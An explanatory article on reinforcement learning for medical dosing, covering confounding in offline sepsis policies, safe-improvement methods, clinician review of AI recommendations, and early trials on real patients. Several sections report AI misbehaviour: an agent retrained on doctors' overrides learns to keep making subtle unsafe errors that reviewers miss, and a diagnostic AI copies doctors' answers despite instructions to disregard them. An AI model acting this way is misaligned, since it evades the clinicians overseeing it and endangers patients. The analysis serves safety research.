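The drug reduces deaths by a fifth in both groups. But across all patients, mortality is more than twice as high among those who received it, because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill. Severity is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

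If the records include severity, the agent can compare patients within each group and see that the drug helps. But a doctor may judge severity partly from signs that nobody records, such as the colour of the patient's skin or how hard it is to wake them. An agent without that information sees only the bottom row and learns to avoid the drug.

More data doesn't solve this. With two million patients in the same proportions, mortality would still be 32.8% with the drug and 14% without it. The confidence intervals would be narrower, so the agent would be more certain of the wrong answer. Adding hospitals doesn't help either if their doctors also give the drug mainly to sicker patients.

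Gottesman and colleagues illustrate confounding with intravenous fluid. Severely ill patients may receive it earlier and still do worse, which makes early fluid look harmful. They add that confounding is harder to correct when treatment is a series of decisions, because each dose affects the patient's condition, which then affects later doses.

Even recorded information can cause confounding if the agent's states leave it out. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states, and two patients in the same state may differ in ways that their doctors noticed and acted on. Importance sampling has the same problem, because b(a|s) gives every patient in a state the same probability of receiving a given treatment.

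Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. When doctors stop trying to prolong a dying patient's life, they may stop the vasopressor, and an agent could attribute the death to stopping it. Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding patients who had stopped receiving vasopressors by the end of data collection and died within the next 24 hours. This is a reasonable way to guess the doctors' intentions, which the records don't state directly.

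Researchers can reduce confounding by recording more of what doctors know. They can also calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse a result. But they can't show from the records alone that no such factor exists. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns the drug at random rather than according to the patient's condition.

### Policies that stay close to the records

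Offline agents also tend to be too optimistic about rare treatments. Suppose 85% of 4,000 patients survived on one dose, while all four patients who received another dose survived. The second dose looks better, but four survivors are weak evidence. An agent in a simulator would try the dose again and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't, and because it picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it tends to favor treatments that look good only by chance. Researchers have developed several conservative methods to reduce this bias.

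The simplest approach is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely gave, as Komorowski and colleagues did. This ensures that the records contain some evidence about each recommended treatment, but it doesn't prove that the resulting policy is better or safer than the doctors'.

The agent could also make its estimates pessimistic by subtracting 1/√n from each dose's survival rate, where n is the number of patients who received that dose. The rare dose would then score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the common one about 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data. With a large enough penalty, its estimate of a policy's value is provably no higher than the true value, with high probability. This helps developers avoid overestimating a policy, but a policy can still be worse than current care even when its lower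 bound is accurate.

Safe policy improvement makes the comparison with current care explicit. It requires that

Pr(value of the new policy < value of the doctors' policy − ζ) ≤ δ

where ζ is a small allowance for error. One version copies the doctors wherever there are fewer than a chosen number of records for a state and action, and optimises only where there are more. Raising that number makes ζ smaller, but the policy copies the doctors more often and has less room to improve on them.

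Another version applies the Seldonian test described earlier to past records. It keeps the doctors' policy unless a lower bound on the new policy's value is higher than the doctors' results. Suppose 81% of patients survive under current care and 86% would survive under the new policy. With a 95% confidence bound, the test needs about 130 matching patients for a 50% chance of approving the new policy. If only 1 record in 1,024 matches, that takes about 133,000 records.

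All these proofs assume that the states include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If the states leave something out, a pessimistic estimate can still be too high, and a "safe improvement" can be worse than current care. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that RL from past records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because evaluation works best when a new policy is close to what doctors already do.

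### Keeping the patient's condition familiar too

Even if a policy chooses a common dose at every step, it might give those doses in a sequence that no doctor has used, and so take the patient into a condition that the records don't cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents OGSRL, a method designed to prevent this.

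OGSRL first learns a "guardian", a classifier for whether the records cover a given combination of patient condition and dose. It then learns a model of how patients respond to treatment and trains a policy in that model, using a CMDP. One constraint limits how often the policy enters situations that the guardian classifies as not covered. The others limit physical harm, which Yan and colleagues defined as blood oxygen saturation below 92% or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These harm constraints are needed because the guardian only checks whether doctors have treated similar patients in a similar way, and that treatment may have been harmful.

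The main safety theorem concerns the gap between the learned model and real patients. It states that if developers tighten each harm limit by at least

ε_k + ε_H + a chosen safety margin

then the policy will meet the original limits on real patients with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. Its reward will also be close to the best that the limits allow. Here ε_k is the error from learning the model with limited data, and ε_H covers everything that might go wrong after the first H steps. The number β is the allowed chance of leaving the covered region during those steps, and δ is the chance that the data are misleading.

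With realistic numbers, the theorem gives no protection. Yan and colleagues used 20 steps of four hours. If γ is 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, their formula makes ε_H about 80 times the largest possible total harm. Tightening a harm limit by that much would make it negative, and no policy can meet a negative limit. For ε_H to fall to 1% of the maximum, H would need to be more than 900 steps, or about 150 days. A smaller γ would reduce ε_H, but the argument that the policy stays in the covered region requires γ to be close to 1.

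The other term, ε_k, shrinks slowly as data accumulates. With 13 patient features and two doses, halving it takes about a billion times as much data, even under the most favourable assumption about how smoothly responses vary.

The theorem about the guardian also contains an error. The theorem uses the number of records N and a tolerance t to bound the chance that the guardian accepts situations outside the covered region. The stated bound is exp(−2N²t), but the proof in the appendix gives exp(−2Nt²). For a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the stated bound requires 13 records, while the derived one requires about 15,000. The proof also assumes that one region lies inside another because it has a smaller volume, which doesn't follow. And it treats records as independent, although many come from the same patient.

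The experiments replaced the theorems' guardian and patient model with simpler substitutes, so the proofs wouldn't fully apply to the tested policy anyway. In practice, however, adding the guardian raised how often the policy chose nearly the same doses as doctors from 0.004% to 54.9% of the time. Without it, the policy also took simulated patients far outside the range of the records.

### Why a 78% cut in estimated mortality is not an observed benefit

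Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on records of 18,923 intensive care stays by patients with sepsis. Using a simulation, they estimated mortality of 1.38% under OGSRL's policy and 6.32% under the doctors' care. No patient received treatment from OGSRL.

The simulation starts with a real patient's condition and lets the policy choose a dose. It then predicts the patient's next condition from what happened to similar patients in the records who received similar doses. The dosing and prediction steps repeat until the simulated patient dies or the simulation ends. The share of simulated patients who die is the estimated death rate under the policy.

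Yan and colleagues used the same kind of model to train the policy and to evaluate it. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain dose helps, the policy can learn to give that dose, and the evaluation will count the mistake as lives saved. Confounding can cause this kind of error, because patients with similar records who received different doses may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

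The simulation also lasts only 20 steps, a little over three days, so a policy that delayed deaths past that point would look as good as one that prevented them.

Importance sampling couldn't check the result either. If the policy agrees with doctors 54.9% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that a 20-step record matches the policy at every step is about 6 in a million. At that rate, we would expect about 0.1 matching records among all 18,923.

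Another reason for caution is that when Yan and colleagues added the guardian to conservative Q-learning, estimated mortality rose from 4.86% to 5.53%, even though agreement with doctors rose from 78.9% to 90.9%. The guardian may have prevented some useful treatments, or it may have removed situations in which the model was too optimistic. We can't tell which from the simulation.

### What records from other hospitals add

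Researchers often test a policy on records from hospitals that did not supply the training data. This external validation can show that a result depended on one hospital's patients or record-keeping. It adds less when few of the new patients received the recommended treatment, or when confounding is similar in both sets of records.

A treatment policy is easier to evaluate from past records for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer, than for sepsis. Doctors choose one course of antibiotics, so a record has to match the policy only once, and the outcome is whether the bacteria are gone. In *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025), Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues trained an agent on a European registry of 38,049 patients. Treatment succeeded in 94.1% of the 2,988 patients whose doctors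 had prescribed what the agent recommended, and in 88.1% of the others.

The external data covered 7,186 patients, but only 128 of them had received the recommended treatment. The treatment succeeded in 92.8% of those 128 (confidence interval 88.4% to 97.1%), which means about nine failures. A success rate of 88.1% would have produced about 15. This difference of six patients is modest support for Higgins and colleagues' claim that the external data confirm that their results generalise.

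The comparison of success rates also did not adjust for differences between the groups. For example, clinics that prescribe the recommended drugs may be better at getting patients to finish the course. The 6-point difference may therefore not be entirely due to the drugs, although the agent's recommendations could still be right, since they favour combinations that had already done well in other research.

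A larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. It used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), the training data came from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the validation data came from another 628 patients at those hospitals and 10,217 elsewhere.

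In a summary for clinicians, Lesnick reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The model also recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for doctors. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of the other patients died, this ratio would mean that about 26% of the matching group died, a relative reduction of 14%.

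The large external group makes it less likely that the result is due to something peculiar to the Californian hospitals. But patients who start vasopressin at a high norepinephrine dose have often become sicker by then, and adjustment can correct only for differences that the records capture. The study therefore shows only an association between earlier vasopressin and lower in-hospital mortality. *CHEST Physician*, a magazine for lung and critical care specialists, made a stronger, causal claim in its headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*.

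*ABC’S of AI*, a guide to interpreting such studies, advises caution because the estimated benefit is larger than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials tested the drugs rather than the model's rule for when to start them, so they don't directly contradict the model. The guide notes that better timing might increase the benefit.

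A randomised trial can test the timing itself. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches, in a random order, between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and adding it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the strategy in force when a patient arrives is random, the comparison doesn't depend on knowing everything the doctors knew. The trial will test whether earlier vasopressin saves lives, but not whether the model's recommendations for individual patients are better than a single threshold for everyone.

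## Will a clinician who reviews each recommendation catch the unsafe ones?

A policy learned from past records may contain dangerous errors that no one can detect from those records. The usual safeguard is to have the agent recommend a dose and a doctor make the decision, which works only if doctors notice the bad recommendations.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians catch unsafe AI recommendations about sepsis. Three of the five researchers had helped to develop the AI Clinician.

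Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined each patient and prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

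Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected heart valves and high blood pressure. There were 228 trials in total, 76 of which involved an unsafe recommendation. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The paper's abstract compares this with 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure is at least 36%.

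Each doctor had two unsafe trials, and in one of them the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both with less than five years' experience in intensive care, gave way and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

### Whether explanations helped

The screen also showed four explanations with each recommendation, such as the measurements that influenced it most and the predicted change in the risk of death. In theory, these could help a doctor spot faulty reasoning.

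Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. An explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

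The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Every recommendation came with all four types of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped doctors stop unsafe doses.

### What the 83% depends on

The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and Festor and colleagues say this may have inflated the stopping rate. A shield with a dose cap could block an extreme overdose without a doctor. Doctors are most needed to catch harmful doses that look plausible, which the experiment did not test.

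The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients, and someone asked them every time whether they would stop the dose. The researchers invented all the AI output and made a third of it unsafe, but a hospital would be unlikely to use an agent that was wrong so often.

The 29% is uncertain too, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. Some of the "needless" stops may have been reasonable disagreements.

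### The same rates when errors are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop the same proportions as in the simulation:

| | Stopped | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe | 2,871 | 7,029 | 9,900 |
| All | 2,954 | 7,046 | 10,000 |

Review would reduce the share of unsafe doses from 1% of all recommendations to about 0.24% of accepted ones. But only about 1 in 36 of the recommendations the clinician stopped would be unsafe, compared with roughly 6 in 10 in the simulation. If the agent makes one recommendation an hour for 80 hours per patient, 10,000 recommendations cover 125 patients, and about one patient in eight would still receive at least one unsafe dose.

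Reviewing every recommendation would also take a lot of time. The simulated cases took an average of 5.4 minutes each, including the examination, so 10,000 reviews would take 900 hours at that pace.

### Why doctors might miss more on a real ward

Staff who receive many false alarms start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Doctors who review an agent's doses could similarly become less willing to block them after noticing that nearly all the doses they blocked didn't need to be.

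In a standard model of detection, each recommendation gives the doctor an impression of danger, and the doctor stops any dose for which that impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions of safe and unsafe doses follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Stopping rates of 83% for unsafe doses and 29% for safe ones put the centres of the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If doctors raised their threshold until they stopped only 5% of safe doses, they would stop only about 45% of unsafe ones. Needless stops would fall from 2,871 to 495, but the number of unsafe doses that get through would rise from 17 to about 55.

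Psychologists have observed a shift like this in people who search images for rare targets. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people missed more targets when targets appeared in 10% of cases or fewer. The effect also appears in simulated airport screening and in real breast cancer screening. Dosing is a different task, so we don't know how large the effect would be there, but an error rate of 1% would be far below the 33% in the simulation.

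Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice and overlook evidence against it, could also make clinicians miss more unsafe recommendations. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the other three, they lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers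 Clinicians Wrong*.

Less obvious errors can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

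*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear infections, found that automation bias was strongest in medical students and absent in doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Reliance on AI also varies with the setting. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they trusted them less than the correct ones. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice.

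A hospital therefore can't assume that its own doctors would stop 83%. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. The same exercise could measure what share of plausible errors they catch. With 200 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, at least for those doctors in those conditions.

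### When overrides become training data

Each time a doctor accepts or stops a dose, the agent receives feedback it could learn from. In the example above, 2,871 of the 2,954 stops would penalise the agent for recommending a safe dose, and 17 acceptances would reward it for recommending an unsafe one.

With enough feedback, the agent could learn despite random errors, but doctors' errors are likely to follow a pattern. Many doctors will reject an unfamiliar dose even if it is better than usual care, which teaches the agent to return to what doctors already do. Many will also accept a harmful dose that looks normal, which teaches the agent to recommend it more often.

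Retraining can make review less effective. Suppose an agent makes 100 unsafe recommendations, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and doctors catch 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones, or 83 in total. The agent learns from these rejections and stops making the obvious errors. Doctors still catch only 7 of the 20 subtle ones, so the share they catch falls from 83% to 35%, even though the number they miss falls from 17 to 13. The agent also receives 13 approvals and only 7 rejections for its subtle errors, which encourages it to keep making them.

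Meanwhile, the number of correct stops has fallen from 83 to 7. A hospital might take this as a reason to relax its reviews, although most of the danger to patients remains. (A later section covers staged physician review in Utah.)

Needless stops are also hard to discover afterwards, because the patient never receives the stopped dose.

Better records would help with some of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result, the final decision and any overrides. Developers could then tell which doctors chose the agent's dose independently and which switched to it. A switch is weak evidence that the agent was right, because the advice may have caused it. Developers could also ask senior doctors to judge a sample of stops and acceptances before the agent learns from any of them.

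### Offering several treatments instead of one

A set-valued policy offers every treatment that it estimates to be nearly as good as the best one. The doctor then chooses, using information that the agent lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a policy like this for sepsis. It aims to satisfy

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

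where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and ζ is the loss that developers will tolerate. V(s) is the expected return if the doctor picks the worst treatment on offer, both now and at every later step. The later steps matter because small losses accumulate. A doctor who gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten steps ends up with only 60% of it.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to records of 20,940 patients with ζ = 0.05, and half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. Many sets contained similar doses, which makes clinical sense. But the policy sometimes rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither, so a doctor would see two opposite treatments marked as acceptable. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would be similar with either treatment, but confounding could also explain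 the ratings.

Their proof requires that patients never return to an earlier state and that no reward is negative. The sepsis model meets neither condition, because patients can return to an earlier state and a death scores −100. The researchers also did not test how doctors would choose from the sets.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies single treatment decisions. One of its methods estimates a range for each treatment's average result and excludes a treatment only if its whole range lies below another's. If the ranges for survival are 80–90% for treatment A, 78–86% for B and 60–75% for C, the doctor can choose between A and B.

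If the ranges are valid, the set contains at least one of the best treatments with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen error rate. Some treatments in the set may still be unsafe, because a set of all possible treatments, including lethal ones, would also meet this guarantee. The method also assumes that the records include every confounder.

On records of trauma patients, the policy that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues preferred left the decision about a massive blood transfusion to the doctor in 15% of cases. Its estimated results were close to those of the doctors' actual decisions. But the researchers assumed that doctors would choose from the sets of options it offered much as they had prescribed in the past, and did not observe any doctor using them.

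Experiments give mixed support for offering people a choice of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-control game. Those who chose from a list narrowed by an AI agent did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), however, participants with one available action decided faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six, although they felt less autonomous. A longer list probably helps only if people can recognise when the agent's first choice is wrong.

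### Letting the agent withhold advice

An agent can also learn to defer, withholding doubtful advice and leaving the decision to the doctor. Such an agent resembles one that asks experts for help while it learns, but it defers in order to treat the current patient well.

Evaluations of this approach usually assume that doctors who receive no advice decide as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. These are their results for the causes on which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system had flagged it as doubtful:

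| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments is statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

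Deferral could work less well on a real ward than in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. An agent on a ward would not have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions with confidence.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that doctors see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 people classified images of galaxies that an AI had deferred. Those who saw mostly one type classified that type less accurately, apparently because they expected a more even mix. A doctor's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) warns that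 unnecessary deferrals can also delay care and add to clinicians' workload.

### Asking for the doctor's decision first

Doctors who commit to a decision before they see the advice may be less likely to adopt a bad recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment, found this effect in trainee teachers. The doctors in the sepsis simulation also prescribed before they saw the AI's dose, so the 83% already reflects any protection this gives.

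Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 doctors on diagnosing written cases. Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored about nine points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first than when they gave their own first.

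This is weak evidence about safety, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors. When advice is usually right, doctors who follow it more closely tend to score higher.

The order affected the AI as well. When it received the doctor's answers first, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. It would be safer for the doctor and the AI to record their answers before either sees the other's.

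Warning clinicians about doubtful advice can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the warnings may work less well on real errors, because the models that rate the advice might make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They had no particular reason to share the planted ones.

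## What happened when RL agents were tried on real patients?

The doctors in those experiments treated mannequins or read case descriptions. In a few other studies, RL agents have affected the care of real patients. Zhao notes that medical RL has produced many policies but little evidence from using them. Several of the studies below had no comparison group. The agents ranged from one that controlled an anaesthetic to one that scheduled exercises.

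### An anaesthetic given to 15 volunteers

The riskiest of these agents controlled propofol, a drug that makes people unconscious and can suppress breathing and lower blood pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) tested it on 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 26, none of whom was having surgery.

Sensors on the scalp measured the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 (no electrical activity in the brain) to 100 (fully awake). The agent had to hold BIS at 40 for about half an hour and at 60 for another half hour, in random order. Every five seconds it received the distance between BIS and the target, and the change in that distance over the past 15 seconds. It then set the pump to one of 15 rates, from zero to 60 milligrams of propofol a minute. A reading 8 points from the target earned a reward of −8.

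Moore and colleagues trained the agent in 50 million simulated sessions with a virtual 21-year-old man, then tested it on a more varied set of 1,000 virtual patients. They froze its policy before the first volunteer arrived. They had considered letting it keep learning, but a fixed policy made it easier to get ethics approval and would make it easier to satisfy regulators later.

There was no control group, so the researchers set goals based on earlier studies of automatic controllers. One goal was to keep BIS within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time. The paper's summary gives a median of 85.5% across volunteers, but the paper's figures for the individual volunteers have a median of 76.1%, which misses the goal.

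For eight volunteers, the BIS target rose from 40 to 60, so the agent had to let them partly wake up. It can't remove propofol from the body, so it stopped the pump and waited. In five of the eight, BIS stayed low until a clinician roused them. They had apparently drifted from anaesthesia into ordinary sleep. Sleep also lowers BIS, but the simulator did not include it.

This error was harmless because it led the agent to withhold the drug. An error in the other direction could be dangerous. Moore and colleagues note that muscle activity has raised BIS readings in surgical patients, and a falsely high reading would lead the agent to give more propofol to someone already deeply unconscious. Limiting the pump to 15 rates doesn't prevent this, because a permitted rate can still be too high for a particular patient. The agent also could not reliably handle a long loss of the BIS signal.

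An anaesthetist started the automatic control, and the team monitored vital signs throughout. The paper gives no count of adverse events. It mentions that one session was cut short because someone set up the pump wrongly after changing a syringe, a hazard that no guarantee about a policy would cover.

### Insulin for 16 hospital patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that recommends insulin doses. They first used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model of how glucose responds to insulin. They then trained the agent's policy on this model, with a penalty for departing from the doses doctors had given.

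The reward depended on glucose and ranged from −1 to 1. Every reading below 70 mg/dL scored −1, so the reward gave the agent no more reason to avoid a life-threatening low of 30 than a mild low of 65. This made the doctors' doses and their review of the agent's advice more important.

The researchers tested the agent in stages. On the records of 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then judged its advice at the bedside of 20 patients. Finally, the team ran a trial in which 16 patients received doses based on the agent's advice for up to five days. The agent could choose doses of 1 to 40 units. Doctors confirmed or rejected the doses twice a day, and they adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

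Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and patients spent only about 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Nobody had a low severe enough to require another person's help. But the trial had no comparison group, and these patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall they observed. The trial shows that supervised use is feasible, but not that the agent improves on ordinary care.

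A larger trial had a randomized control group, although its system may not have used RL. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system only as AI-based. The researchers randomly assigned 75 patients to doses that the system recommended and doctors confirmed, and 74 to doses chosen by senior specialists. Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time in the first group and 73.6% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, and its lower end was well within the 6-point shortfall that the researchers had set as acceptable. Neither group had any episodes of severely low glucose.

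Doctors in that trial adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. This could mean that the advice was good or that the doctors hardly checked it. The trial can't distinguish between the two because it included no deliberate errors to test whether the doctors would catch them.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials, including this one, and found no increase in severe low blood sugar. The systems ranged from dose calculators to neural networks that control insulin pumps, and one trial had only six participants. The review therefore provides modest evidence about AI dosing in general and little about RL in particular.

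### Harms that 16 patients could not rule out

The 2023 insulin trial is the larger of the two drug studies that definitely used RL. None of its 16 patients had a severe blood-sugar low, which puts the upper limit on the risk at 17% (the 3/n rule, which is only approximate for groups this small, gives 19%). The results are therefore compatible with an agent that causes a severe low in one patient in six.

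Rarer harms could easily have gone unseen. If a harm affects 1 patient in 20, there is a 44% chance that it won't occur in a group of 16. If it affects 1 in 100, the chance is 85%. The upper limits on risk are higher for subgroups. If four of the 16 patients had poor kidney function, the limit for them would be 53%. Counting the trial by Ying and colleagues as an RL study would raise the number of patients to 75 and lower the overall limit to 4%.

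These limits also apply to the agent and the doctors together. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, and nobody knows how the rejected doses would have affected patients. A five-day trial can't reveal harms that take longer to appear. The researchers also excluded pregnant women, people with planned surgery and people with acute complications of diabetes.

The rule can't be applied to the propofol study because its paper doesn't report how many adverse events occurred. Even if there were none, the upper limit on the adverse event rate would be about 18%. The agent made roughly 11,000 dosing decisions during the two half-hour periods, but the limit depends on the number of people, and only 15 took part.

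### An agent that learns which therapy sessions work

When a mistake does less damage, researchers can let an agent learn from the people it treats. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for such a trial at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with 320 patients with chronic low back pain. The researchers would randomly assign each patient to one of two groups. One group would receive standard cognitive behavioural therapy in ten hour-long telephone sessions. For the other group, an agent would choose each week between an hour with a therapist, 15 minutes with a therapist, and an automated call.

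Every patient would start with an hour-long session. Patients would then wear pedometers and report their step counts daily by automated call, and the agent would use the counts as its reward. It would learn from each patient's progress and from that of similar patients, so later patients would benefit from the experience of earlier ones.

In simulations by Piette and colleagues, this approach achieved 93% of standard therapy's improvement in physical activity with 44% of the therapist time. The simulations assumed that anyone who responds to an automated call would also respond to a therapist. The protocol contains no results from patients.

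Step counts are an easily measured proxy for what patients want. A patient might walk less because of the weather, or walk more despite worse pain. The trial's planned main outcome was how much pain interfered with daily life. Measuring this separately from the reward lets researchers find out whether an agent that increases step counts also helps with pain.

The trial would also test how the agent learns rather than a single policy, so a good average result would not show that every policy it used worked well.

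### Randomising the same person many times

Prompts to be more active carry even less risk, and they allow a different kind of experiment. A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises whether a person receives a prompt. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies on encouraging physical activity, with helping to establish both this design and the use of contextual bandits in this field. Contextual bandits are a simple form of RL that chooses each action for its immediate result and ignores its effect on later decisions.

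Suppose 40 people each carry a phone that can suggest a walk five times a day for six weeks. On each of these 8,400 occasions, the phone randomly sends a suggestion or doesn't. Researchers can then compare how much people walk in the next half hour with and without a suggestion.

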